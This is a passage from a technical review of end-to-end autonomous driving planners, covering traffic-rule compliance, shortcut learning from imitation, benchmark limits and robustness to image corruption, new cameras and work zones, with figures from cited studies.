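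Zhang and colleagues added the missing labels, using their detector where no human labels existed. They trained planners to predict the position and type of each light and sign as an extra task. On some datasets, they also gave the planners a short text identifying which lights and signs govern the car's lane. All six planners they tried improved. On Bench2Drive, VAD's driving score rose from 42.3 to 56.4 and DriveTransformer's from 63.5 to 68.3. On navhard, the EPDMS of LTF, a simple regression planner, rose from 25.1 to 28.9.

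LTF gained 3.8 points from learning both lights and signs but 1.6 from lights alone, so signs matter as well. It gained only 1.1 points when it learned where the lights and signs were but not what they meant. The way the labels were added mattered too. When the researchers made lights and signs 13 extra categories in LTF's existing road-mapping task, the score fell to 24.3, which they attributed to the large background areas outweighing a few small objects.

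Separate recognition modules can also help planners obey lights and signs. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) describes a system that detects lights and signs and passes the result to a language-model planner as text. The system reduced red-light and stop-sign violations for both planners tested, LMDrive and BEVDriver. The improvement was less consistent for stop signs, possibly because the benchmark has few of them.

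The opposite mismatch occurs when the expert has information that the planner copying it lacks. CARLA's expert programs usually have access to every light and speed limit in the town. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, point out that such an expert may obey a light outside the camera's view, or a speed limit that the planner doesn't receive. The planner is then trained on examples in which the car stops or slows for no visible reason, and it can't learn the rule from them.

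They restricted the expert to lights that the cameras could see, and capped its speed at the posted limit or the usual speed of nearby traffic, whichever was lower. They also stopped it from reacting to hidden road users and made it more cautious near visible ones. Trained on the new drives, the same planner improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 km and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. This supports the missing-input explanation, but they made all these changes together, so how much of the improvement came from the changes to lights and speed limits is unknown.

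### Rare braking and its weight in training

Lights and signs are common in driving recordings, but few frames capture a light changing what the car does. In the recordings that Sudhakar and colleagues used, about 38% of frames contain a light relevant to the car. The car brakes hard in about 1.5% of frames and sets off from rest in about 2.8%. Imitation learning averages the error over all frames, so a planner that cruises accurately can do well in training even if it brakes late.

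Many red-light stops also teach a planner less about traffic lights than they seem to, because when another car is already waiting at the light, the planner could learn to stop without using the light at all. The *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) excludes these cases because the car ahead directly influences the driving.

RedLight-VLA tackles the imbalance with extra weight. A program examines the human's next five seconds of driving and gives a frame a weight above 1 if the driver brakes hard, slows markedly or sets off from rest, up to a maximum of 15. Training then rescales the weights so that their average stays at 1:

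adjusted weight = weight × number of frames / sum of all weights

Hard braking occurs in 1.5% of frames. If each of these frames had a weight of 15 and every other frame had a weight of 1, the hard-braking frames would make up about 19% of the total weight (0.225 / (0.225 + 0.985)).

The second change is the separate output, in which the planner has to predict whether a relevant light is red or green and where the nearest stop line is. Existing perception software supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them by hand.

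| Version | Crosses the line at red (%) | Stops wrongly at green (%) | Speed error at the stop line (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3 | 3.2 | 0.816 |
| Separate outputs only | 6.8 | 4.0 | 0.773 |
| Separate outputs and extra weight | 6.8 | 3.9 | 0.712 |

The effect on red lights is small, and it comes with more false stops at green. Adding the extra weight to the separate outputs left the red-light figure unchanged, and Sudhakar and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the weight alone on these figures. They also give no margins of error, so a difference of half a percentage point might be partly chance. The clearer benefit was general accuracy. The combined version's distance from the human's path after three seconds fell by 7% in scenes with a relevant light or stop line and by 8% elsewhere, so the gain wasn't specific to traffic rules.

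This test is open-loop, so a planner whose first plan crosses the line might still replan and stop in time. But the results are evidence that low training weight on braking isn't the main cause of running red lights. If it were, greatly increasing that weight should have helped more.

### Rewarding the rule instead of copying a driver

Another option is to score compliance with the rule directly. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) does this for three parts of the UK Highway Code: choosing a speed that suits the conditions, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. It first trains a vision-language model on about 20,000 CARLA images to copy the throttle and steering of a rule-based driver, then continues with reinforcement learning.

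For each scene, the model proposes four actions. A program estimates where each would take the car over a short period and checks the rules that apply. The reward is

average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules kept − squared difference from the expert's action

where a rule scores +1 if the action keeps it and −1 if the action breaks it. When two rules apply, keeping both earns 1.05 and breaking one earns 0.025, before the deduction for differing from the expert. Rules therefore usually outweigh small differences from the expert.

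Dagda and colleagues compared three RL methods. GRPO and a variant called GDPO gave nearly the same results. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide the rewards by their spread within the group, did best.

| Measure | Imitation only | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks passed (%) | 92.9 | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| Safe speed, from −1 to +1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Safe distance, from −1 to +1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
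| Giving way, from −1 to +1 | −1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error (%) | 47.4 | 21.2 | 19.2 |

The imitation-trained model passed 92.9% of the checks but failed to slow down every time it should have given way. Reinforcement learning nearly or completely fixed this, but did little to improve following distance, which also depends on what the car ahead does.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to rewarding the rules. The throttle error more than halved during RL, which suggests that the imitation model had not yet learned to copy the expert well. That model had made only four passes through its training data, while the RL stage made 15 and still rewarded copying. A fairer comparison would continue the imitation training for as long as the RL stage.

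Leaving out one rule at a time raises the same doubt. With all three rules in the reward, the model never failed to give way in the test. Without the giving-way rule, it failed 6.1% of the time. But it also failed 5.4% of the time without the speed rule, even though the reward still included giving way. If these percentages count only the scenes where the rule applies, most of the improvement came from something other than the reward for giving way. The results for following distance fit the expected pattern better. Violations rose from 5.9% to 8.0% without the following-distance rule and stayed below 6% when either of the other rules was left out.

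Imitation also can't teach a rule that the expert breaks. On icy roads, the imitation model kept to a safe speed only 43.6% of the time, compared with 100% after RL. Dagda and colleagues blame demonstrations that didn't always follow the rules. This explanation makes sense, but the exact figure is doubtful because some of the "ice" may be wet road. They describe the recorded weather as clear or rainy, and a vision-language model labelled the road surfaces.

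All these tests used recorded CARLA images, and similar rule checks produced both the reward and the final score. The study shows that RL can train a model to pass automated rule checks, which is a necessary step, but nobody has yet tested this model while it drives.

### Right of way

Giving way is harder than stopping at a red light because the right action depends on what other people are about to do. At a yield sign, the car may need to stop, slow down or continue, whereas it must stop at a red light whoever is around.

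The fine-tuned PlanT-2 passed 96.2% of the speed scenes but only 57.2% of the priority scenes, although it received the signs in both. The original PlanT-2 with hand-written rules passed 82.6% of the priority scenes, so at least that many were passable. The fine-tuned planner complied about 81% of the time at crosswalks and roundabouts, and over a third of all its violations happened there.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* reports that junctions without traffic lights and giving way to emergency vehicles are also among the harder Bench2Drive scenarios for most planners. Each scenario has only five routes, so the results for any one planner are rough, but the pattern is similar across several types of planner.

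The expert may again be part of the problem. A program that knows the exact speed of every oncoming car can turn safely through a small gap, but a planner that copies the turn has to estimate those speeds from its sensors, and a small error could cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made their expert treat oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across traffic, so that its examples leave room for small errors by the planner.

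### Scores that do not check the rule

Benchmark scores affect which planners developers keep and which faults they notice. PDMS doesn't measure compliance with traffic lights or signs, and EPDMS measures it only for lights. These scores can't directly cause violations in a planner trained only by imitation, because they aren't used in its training.

Even that check rarely separates good planners from bad ones. On navhard, LTF has an EPDMS of just 25.1, but its traffic-light subscores in the two stages are 99.5 and 98.0. When lights and signs were added, those subscores rose by less than one point each, while LTF's second-stage collision score rose from 77.7 to 80.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better safety and rule compliance, but most of the measured improvement was in safety, and the benchmark couldn't have shown an improvement in obeying signs.

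Some other measures combine rule-breaking with different kinds of mistakes. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) uses a "dynamic infraction rate" that adds red-light and stop-sign violations to collisions with other road users. This helps find problems with speed control, but the rate could stay the same if a planner had fewer collisions and ran more red lights.

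Smirnova and colleagues checked whether ordinary scores predict sign compliance across their eight standard planners and the fine-tuned one. The rank correlation between driving score and pass rate was −0.20, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Collision rate predicted pass rate much better, with a correlation of −0.93, so planners with fewer collisions usually passed more scenes. But collision rate had almost no relation to success in the routing scenes, where a car can drive the wrong way down an empty one-way street without hitting anything. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from nine planners, five of them closely related.

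Separate counts can also show that a rule is not the main problem. *TrajWAM* (2026) lists every infraction by its planner on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The car reached its destination on 190 routes, but 24 of those still counted as failures because of an infraction. Nine of these infractions were departures from the route, eight were collisions with vehicles, and only one was running a red light. Many Bench2Drive routes have no red light, so these counts don't give the rate of violations per light. But they suggest that a planner can learn to stop at red lights in a simulator and still have trouble following the route and avoiding other vehicles.

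## Shortcuts learned by copying human drivers

A planner that stops at every red light in a set of recordings may have learned to respond to a different cue, such as a stopped car ahead, its own car already slowing down, or the driver's braking a moment earlier. Each of these cues can predict the driver's next action about as well as the light does, and imitation learning does not train the planner to rely on the light instead.

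In training, any input that helps predict the driver's path lowers the error, whether the input caused the driver's action or resulted from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera image that includes the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can copy the recordings well by braking when the indicator is on. But when the network drives, the indicator comes on only after it has braked, so nothing makes it start braking for a pedestrian. A second network that gets the same image with the dashboard masked has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives better than the first.

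Testing the network on recordings it hasn't seen doesn't expose the problem, because a human is driving in those too and the indicator still matches the brake. To find out whether the indicator matters, someone would have to switch it on by hand and watch whether the driver brakes, which doesn't happen in recordings of ordinary driving.

### Ninety-nine frames at a red light

Suppose a car stands at a red light for 99 frames and moves off in the hundredth. A planner that receives the driver's previous action and repeats it is right in 99% of the frames. A planner that uses the light but misreads it in two frames is right in 98%, so the planner that ignores the light scores better in training.

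In training, the copying planner makes only one mistake, in frame 100, which is an error of 1%. By frame 101 the recorded human has moved off, so the previous action is "go" and the planner repeats it correctly. When the planner drives, its own previous action at frame 100 is "stay", so it stays in that frame and every later one, and the car stands at the green light indefinitely.

Giving rare frames more weight, as RedLight-VLA does, reverses this comparison. If the hundredth frame counts 15 times as much as each other frame, the copying planner's error rises from 1% to 13% (15/114), while the error of the planner that misreads two ordinary frames falls from 2% to 1.8% (2/114). The weighting helps only if the program that assigns it picks out the right frames, and copying still gives the correct answer in all the others.

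### Inertia and copied actions

Most planners receive the car's speed rather than the driver's previous action, but a speed of zero predicts the driver's next action nearly as well. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained camera planners on simulated drives in CARLA. A stationary car in those drives nearly always stayed still in the next frame, so the planners linked low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had difficulty setting off again, which the paper called the inertia problem.

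Leaving out the speed creates a different problem, because a planner can't tell from a single image how fast the car is going, so it can't learn when to brake. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict the speed from the image. They wanted the network to pick up visual cues such as free space, bends and traffic lights, so it would depend less on the speed input.

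According to *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), speeding the car up to overcome inertia can cause collisions, so the paper addresses inertia and collisions together. Adding more information about the car's own motion can also make driving worse. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), each extra variable spreads the training data over more combinations of values, so the car is more likely to meet one that the data barely covers.

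De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of the previous action directly. In standard control tasks and video games, they added the previous action to the network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number drawn on the screen. The networks and the demonstrations were otherwise the same. Networks with the extra input needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but played worse.

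They found the same pattern in earlier results from a planner that drove in the video game GTA V, with and without its own past path as an input:

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts vary a lot between runs, but the planner that predicted the expert less well did better on all three driving measures. This is a problem for speed limits, because a planner needs memory to obey them, and that memory can also include what the driver was just doing.

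One remedy is to learn which inputs to hide. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network with random sets of inputs hidden, then searched for the best set to hide, either by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. In the dashboard example, the search should favour hiding the indicator. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so the method fits a simple model to the results instead of trying every set. The method needs inputs that can be separated, but an indicator in a camera image is just a group of pixels.

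A more general remedy is DAgger, in which the planner drives and an expert repeatedly shows what it should have done. This is expensive and could be dangerous in a real car. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each known form of the problem has otherwise needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

The same paper notes that some earlier researchers rejected the causal explanation and blamed distribution shift, in which the planner's own driving takes it into situations the human never recorded. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a false link does no harm until something breaks it. But they suggest different repairs. Developers should collect data from the planner's own driving if the shift is the main problem, whereas hiding a particular input may be enough if that input is the problem.

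### Planning without a camera

For several years, researchers compared planners on nuScenes by measuring how far their plans were from the human driver's path. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists an average error of 0.35 metres for Ego-MLP, a small network that uses the ego state and no camera images, and 0.66 metres for UniAD, which uses six cameras. Ego-MLP also had a lower collision rate, at 0.37% against 0.62%.

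This is less surprising than it sounds, because in most recordings the car carries on much as before, so its speed and acceleration nearly determine where it will be in three seconds. The result shows that a planner could do well on this test without seeing the road, but not that planners with cameras were ignoring them. Fu and colleagues cite a second finding that suggests they were. Camera planners on nuScenes hardly got worse when researchers blanked out their cameras.

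NAVSIM made the shortcut much less effective by removing the easiest scenes and scoring safety instead of distance. Sural and Rajkumar list these results on navtest:

| Planner | PDMS | Staying on the drivable area | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-state network | 65.6 | 77.3 | 93.0 | 62.8 |
| LTF (cameras) | 83.8 | 92.8 | 97.4 | 79.0 |
| DriveSafer (cameras and lidar) | 90.3 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 84.4 |

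The ego-state network leaves the drivable area in about 23% of the scenes, compared with 7% for LTF, because the car's speed and acceleration don't show where the road goes. Still, its score of 65.6 is about three times that of a planner that holds its speed and heading, so the ego state contains a good deal of information about what the human did next.

A planner with a camera doesn't necessarily depend heavily on the ego state. When Fu and colleagues retrained the imitation-only version of ReCogDrive-2B without the ego state, its PDMS fell by only 0.6 points, from 86.8 to 86.2. The loss from blurring its images also grew by 0.6 points. The ego state seems to help this planner modestly rather than substitute for the camera. But these scores come from navtest, which is open-loop, so they wouldn't reveal a car that stops and fails to set off again.

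Look also mentions planners that rely on the target point, a point further along the route that many CARLA planners receive as navigation input. The expert drives towards these points, so a planner can copy much of its steering by aiming at the next one. A planner that only did this would cut across a bend or hit a car parked in its path. Still, a planner can do surprisingly well with the route alone. With Bench2Drive's default controller, the dummy planner that ignored its cameras came within about five points of UniAD.

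A command such as "left" or "straight" reveals much less about the intended path than a target point does. Removing the command from ReCogDrive-2B lowered its score by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

### Moving one object at a time in PlanT 2.0

Camera planners are difficult to test for shortcuts because changing one thing in the scene means redrawing the image convincingly. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, avoided this problem by using a planner that receives a list of objects and a simple road map instead of images. They could move or delete one object, or turn the car itself, and see how the plan changed. The planner, which appears as PlanT-2 in the traffic-sign tests, learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert. They found shortcuts even though it is a strong planner, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive.

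In the roadworks scenario, a warning sign and some cones block the car's lane, and the expert drives around them. When the researchers moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if they were in its own. It also swerved when the roadworks were moved to the right, out of its way. But when the researchers deleted the cones and left the sign in the lane, it didn't react. Roadworks in CARLA look much alike, so the planner could predict the expert's swerve from the cones without learning where the obstacle was.

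The planner also used its own heading to decide whether the road was clear. PDM-Lite pulls out around an obstacle only when there is a gap in the oncoming traffic, so in the training data a car at an angle to its lane nearly always has a clear road. Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the car on the spot in four scenes where it should have waited for oncoming traffic. In all four, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the angle reached about 10 to 15 degrees. As with the dashboard indicator, the angle results from the decision to go, but the planner uses it as a signal to go. The training data included samples with the car slightly shifted and rotated, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

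Two other faults came from memorising the expert's routine. The planner had learned nearly the same lane change for every obstacle, so when the researchers placed the car closer to the obstacle than usual, the planned path ran into it. In another scenario, where a parked car pulls out in front, the planner recognised the arrangement of parked cars and braked before anything had moved. CARLA times the parked car's move by the speed of the approaching car, so braking early caused a delay that never occurred in the training data. The planner then planned to drive on at 36 km/h when it was less than 6 metres from the parked car.

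Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's speed out of the input because, in early trials, including it did more harm through causal confusion than good. However, the planner then inferred its speed from the speed limit. As they raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to a pedestrian crossing the road, apparently because the planner inferred a higher speed and allowed more room to brake. A car that is already going slowly on a fast road may therefore stop slowing down, or even speed up.

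These tests show which inputs the plans depend on in a small number of scenes, but not how often the shortcuts cause crashes. They also took place in a simulator, with perfect information about other road users. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that camera planners trained on the same drives probably share the faults, because most of the faults come from the data and the expert, but concede that some may be specific to CARLA. The fault with the cones is probably weaker in planners trained on real roads, where roadworks vary more. The fault with the heading may be harder to avoid, because careful human drivers also pull out only when the road is clear.

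More data of the same kind is unlikely to be enough. Codevilla and colleagues found that extra demonstrations brought diminishing gains and sometimes made driving worse in an unfamiliar town. They attributed this to new recordings mostly repeating common behaviour. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore ask for more varied scenarios and a less predictable expert. Variety should help with cones and lane changes, but may do little to stop a planner from copying an input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which such copying solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of data can remove the shortcut.

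### Reading the brake from the acceleration

A similar leak appeared in recordings of real driving. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) developed Released-to-Real, a method for adapting published driving models to a new vehicle. They fine-tuned SimWAM, a diffusion planner, on part of a 51-minute human drive through a city centre. SimWAM's inputs include the front camera and the car's current acceleration.

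If the driver has just started to brake, the acceleration is already negative, and the car slows down along the path that the planner has to copy. The planner can predict this slowdown from the acceleration without identifying why the driver braked. But when the planner is driving, the acceleration depends on its own last plan. If that plan didn't brake, the acceleration won't lead the next plan to brake either.

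Zhu and colleagues found the leak by changing the acceleration input while keeping the camera images fixed. The planner slowed down in response to the acceleration value rather than anything in the scene. To correct this, they calculated the ego state from past positions only. They also set the acceleration to zero in half of the training samples and added random noise to it in the rest. These changes keep the planner from relying on the exact value and encourage it to use the images more.

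After this fine-tuning, the planner succeeded in 84.4% of 90 four-second events in a closed-loop simulator, up from 82.2% for the original. It never stalled, whereas the original stalled in 10% of events. However, collisions rose from 4.4% to 7.8%, which is only three more events. Zhu and colleagues link these to a different fault, a small speed error that builds up as the car replans. It's unclear how much masking the acceleration helped, because the results don't separate its effect from the rest of the fine-tuning.

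The same work suggests that inertia is no longer the typical fault of planners when the car is stopped. Zhu and colleagues also scored single plans from 13 published planners on the test part of the drive. The most common failure was driving into a stopped car ahead when a queue started to move. Nine of the 13 planners did this in at least half of the frames in which the car was waiting in a queue.

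### Replacing the camera images with gray

To test how much a planner depends on its cameras, Fu and colleagues replaced every image with uniform gray, left the other inputs unchanged, and measured how far the planner's PDMS fell. The table compares this drop with the average drop under motion blur, image compression and noise, none of which these planners had seen in the benchmark's corruption training.

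| Planner | PDMS with normal images | Loss with gray images | Average loss with degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoRD, imitation only | 76.6 | 18.6 | 0.30 |
| NoRD, after RL | 85.8 | 36.3 | 0.77 |
| DriveBase+ | 91.3 | 38.3 | 0.60 |

The imitation-only NoRD's score fell the least of all the planners compared when images were degraded, but this is weak evidence of robustness because NoRD makes little use of its camera. Its score also fell far less than the others' when it had no usable image at all. With gray images it still scored about 58, more than the 53 of DriveBase+, although DriveBase+ scores nearly 15 points higher with normal images. The score of DriveBase+ also dropped only slightly with degraded images, and this is better evidence of robustness because DriveBase+ depends heavily on the camera.

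The drop in score with gray images may overstate how much the camera contributes. Planners don't normally train on plain gray images, so the unfamiliar input may cause some of the drop. The ego-state network, which trained without images, scores 65.6, higher than either NoRD or DriveBase+ with gray images.

Reinforcement learning made planners depend more on the camera in all seven pairs that Fu and colleagues compared. The increase ranged from 1.4 points for Qwen-Drive to 17.7 for NoRD. This may be because information about the scene is more useful when a planner is rewarded for staying on the road and avoiding collisions than when it copies a human's path, which it can partly match from the ego state alone. The planners whose dependence on the camera grew most also tended to become more sensitive to degraded images.

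## Roads, weather and cameras unlike the training data

A planner that depends on its camera can fail when the images stop resembling the ones it learned from. Four kinds of distribution shift come from outside the planner rather than from its own driving: worse images, a different camera layout, rare road situations, and drivers who behave in unfamiliar ways. Researchers have measured the effect of worse images most thoroughly, probably because blurring recorded images is easier than collecting rare situations.

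### Blur, darkness and snow

Fu and colleagues ran planners on all 12,146 navtest scenes, first with normal images and then with images artificially damaged in nine ways: blur, halved brightness, motion blur, heavy JPEG compression, random noise, fog, rain, snow and overexposure. They damaged the raw images before any planner processed them, so the conditions were the same for every planner. The table gives each planner's normal PDMS and the points it lost.

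| Planner | Normal PDMS | Blur and dimming (average) | Motion blur, compression and noise (average) | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.71 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 2.50 | 5.77 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 1.44 | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.78 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 2.25 | 1.60 | 7.78 | 12.07 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 7.18 | 4.48 | 30.26 | 32.61 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 2.74 | 2.80 |

The released ReCogDrive, WAM-Flow and AutoVLA models lost 1.94 to 7.18 points on average under blur and dimming. Blur alone lowered ReCogDrive-2B's score by 3.4 points. If that loss came entirely from plans falling from about 93 points to zero, blur would have caused about 440 more plans to score zero.

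AutoVLA lost more than a third of its score in snow. It takes 12 images as input, from three cameras at four moments, and the snow covered all of them. ReCogDrive takes only one image. The number of images might explain some of the difference between the two models' results, but Fu and colleagues didn't test its effect separately.

The output method may matter too. In an imitation-trained ReCogDrive-2B, blur lowered the score by 7.7 points more with regression than with diffusion, and by 23.3 points more with a discrete vocabulary than with diffusion. AutoVLA also uses discrete tokens, but swapping the output method probably exaggerates their weakness under blur, as it did for scores without blur.

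A planner's score in normal conditions only weakly predicts its score in snow. Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models by both scores. Of the 55 possible pairs, 38 kept their order in snow and 17 reversed it, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of (38 − 17) / 55, or 0.38. AutoVLA fell from sixth to last, and OneVL rose from seventh to second. Several models had nearly equal normal scores, so even a mild disturbance would swap some pairs. But snow changed the order much more than noise and overexposure did, under which the correlation was 0.85.

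### Training on damaged images

The obvious remedy is to include damaged images in training. Fu and colleagues used equal shares of normal, blurred and darkened images during imitation learning. Blur and dimming then lowered the score by an average of 0.38 points, down from 2.20, and the score on normal images stayed the same.

The benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of damage in the training images. In one training run, the average loss under motion blur, compression and noise fell by 0.61 points, and almost all of the reduction came from motion blur, which resembles ordinary blur.

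Reinforcement learning (RL) on normal images then raised the normal score from 86.8 to 91.1, but it undid part of the earlier gain by increasing the loss under blur and dimming from 0.38 to 0.84. Under blur, the planner made more progress but left smaller time margins and had more at-fault collisions. It still kept most of its protection, since the same RL on a planner that hadn't trained on damaged images ended with a loss of 2.42. Using damaged images during RL as well cut the loss to 0.19 but did almost nothing for the three unfamiliar kinds of damage.

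After RL, the planner trained on blur and dimming lost an average of 2.41 points in fog, rain, snow and overexposure, while the one trained only on normal images lost 2.61. Developers who want a planner to work in snow therefore probably need to train it on snow, or on something much closer to snow than blur is.

All of these tests apply filters to images taken in good conditions. Real snow also covers lane markings and lengthens braking distances, so the losses on a winter road could be larger. They could also be smaller, because navtest is open-loop, and a car that plans badly from one blurred frame may get a clearer one half a second later.

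### The same planner on a different car

Mounting a camera 20 centimetres higher or fitting a wider lens changes where the same stretch of road appears in the image. A network that has learned to judge distance partly from position in the image may misjudge it on a car with a different camera setup.

In Released-to-Real, Zhu and colleagues tested SimWAM on recordings from their own car in a city centre. They scored its plans with a version of EPDMS that also checks stop signs, crosswalks and obedience to people directing traffic. SimWAM scored 0.623 out of 1 with the car's own front-camera images. When they redrew those images as SimWAM's training camera would have recorded them, the score rose to 0.691 without any change to the network. This is direct evidence that the camera affects the quality of an end-to-end planner's plans, though it comes from one planner on one car.

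A new city and a new style of driving add to the problem. On the test part of the drive, the human scored 0.913 and DrivoR, the best of 14 learned planners, scored 0.782. ReCogDrive scored 0.698, below LTF's 0.759, although it is well ahead of LTF on navtest. ReCogDrive lost points for jerky changes between plans, but it also did worse than LTF at avoiding collisions (0.896 against 0.918).

The study's largest numbers concern object detectors, which locate vehicles in the images but don't plan a path. Zhu and colleagues measured them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding vehicles in the right places without false alarms. StreamPETR, a detector trained on nuScenes, scored 0.041 on a car with five cameras, even though it had the correct camera positions and angles. Three corrections raised this to 0.420 without retraining:

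- Redrawing the images to match the training cameras raised it to 0.200.
- Correcting for camera height raised it to 0.207.
- Restoring the original time between memory updates raised it to 0.420.

The last correction had such a large effect because StreamPETR learned from images half a second apart, while the new car recorded them a tenth of a second apart. In a second detector, for example, shorter intervals make small position errors look like movement, because it estimates speed by dividing a vehicle's change of position by the time between frames. At ten frames per second, it gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 m/s.

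These detector results are only indirect evidence about end-to-end planners, which learn their own perception and can still infer much from the ego state. Redrawing the images raised StreamPETR's score almost fivefold but SimWAM's by only 11%.

Even for planners that take a list of detected objects, better detection doesn't always improve driving. With StreamPETR's corrected output, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed succeeded in 79.9% of closed-loop events, up from 71.4%, and its collision rate fell from 25.8% to 15.2%. But when the corrections raised another detector's precision from 0.204 to 0.405, a learned planner's success rate hardly changed (59.4% to 58.9%).

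### Work zones

In a work zone, the painted lanes may be wrong, the map may be out of date, and cones can send traffic onto the shoulder or the opposite carriageway. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners on 211 work-zone routes in CARLA. Two were public versions of earlier planners, SimLingo (a vision-language planner) and TransFuser++, which were not retrained. The other two were versions of the paper's own planner, BF++, trained on simulated work zones.

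| Planner | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Fully successful routes (%) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 50.2 | 1.5 | about 244 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 74.0 | 37.4 | 71 |
| BF++, camera | 63.0 | 87.3 | 31.3 | 45 |
| BF++, camera and lidar | 64.4 | 87.0 | 34.3 | 47 |

TransFuser++ had more than one collision per route. SimLingo did much better, and it's not clear that training on work zones gave BF++ any advantage over it. When Sahu and colleagues analysed a slightly smaller set of routes, the lidar version of BF++ led SimLingo by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to 13.0, but SimLingo had more routes that were fully successful. In both versions of BF++, a hand-written program used a separate lidar to slow the car for obstacles, which may have prevented some collisions.

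Nobody ran the planners on the same roads without the work zones, so the results don't show how much of the trouble the work zones caused. Weather made little difference to SimLingo, which scored 60.1 on a clear day and 57.9 in a storm at night.

BF++ was trained on data from two CARLA towns and did much worse in four new ones. On other images from the training towns, its planned paths nearly always matched a correct one to within half a metre (an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). In the new towns, that score fell to 0.40. The F1 score for the edges of work zones fell from 0.72 to 0.17.

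Some of that failure occurred because BF++ drew many edges correctly but discarded them for having low confidence scores. When Sahu and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold for reporting an edge from 0.30 to 0.03 in one new town, the F1 score for edges rose from 0.08 to 0.36.

Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, recorded a real work zone on a German motorway, by day and by night. They first tested detectors trained on ordinary roads, using data from a car with a similar sensor layout to limit the effect of camera position. The mean average precision of PETR, a camera-based detector, was 0.11 by day, compared with 0.37 when it trained on the work zone itself. They then trained two planners on different mixtures of data, with these results by day:

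| Training data | UniAD: distance from human's path (m) | UniAD: collisions (%) | VAD: distance from human's path (m) | VAD: collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 7.57 | 6.98 | 8.32 | 6.78 |
| Real work zone only | 0.74 | 2.14 | 0.62 | 1.87 |
| Both | 0.66 | 1.17 | 0.53 | 1.09 |

The planners trained only in simulation were unusable on the real road, with plans that were off by 7 to 8 metres on average within the first two seconds. That is more than two lane widths, so they probably had the speed badly wrong. Adding the same simulated data to real training recordings cut collisions by over 40%. The results with real data are probably better than they would be on other roads, because the training and test recordings come from the same stretch of motorway.

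### Rare events and web-scale pretraining

Waymo's end-to-end dataset covers a wider range of unusual situations, such as people who have fallen in the road, debris on a freeway, and roadworks during a public event. *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts these events at under 0.003% of daily driving, a tenth of the figure in Waymo's own paper.

Pretraining on web images and text might help vision-language planners in scenes like these, because the web contains far more unusual situations than any driving log. Dong and colleagues tested this by changing the image encoder, which turns pixels into features, while keeping the rest of the planner's design the same. They took the pretrained encoders from InternVL3, a family of vision-language models. A "frozen" encoder is not updated while the rest of the planner trains.

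| Image encoder | Rater Feedback Score | Average error over 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (labelled photos), frozen | 7.39 | 3.08 |
| Standard encoder, fine-tuned on driving | 7.79 | 2.15 |
| InternVL3-1B, frozen | 8.09 | 2.42 |
| InternVL3-14B, fine-tuned on driving | 8.13 | 2.19 |
| InternVL3-14B, frozen | 8.17 | 1.88 |
| InternVL3-78B, frozen | 8.24 | 1.74 |

The first five encoders all have about 300 million parameters, so size doesn't explain the differences among them. Pretraining on images and text helped, but further training on driving made the 14B encoder slightly worse. Dong and colleagues think fine-tuning makes the encoder lose some of its general knowledge.

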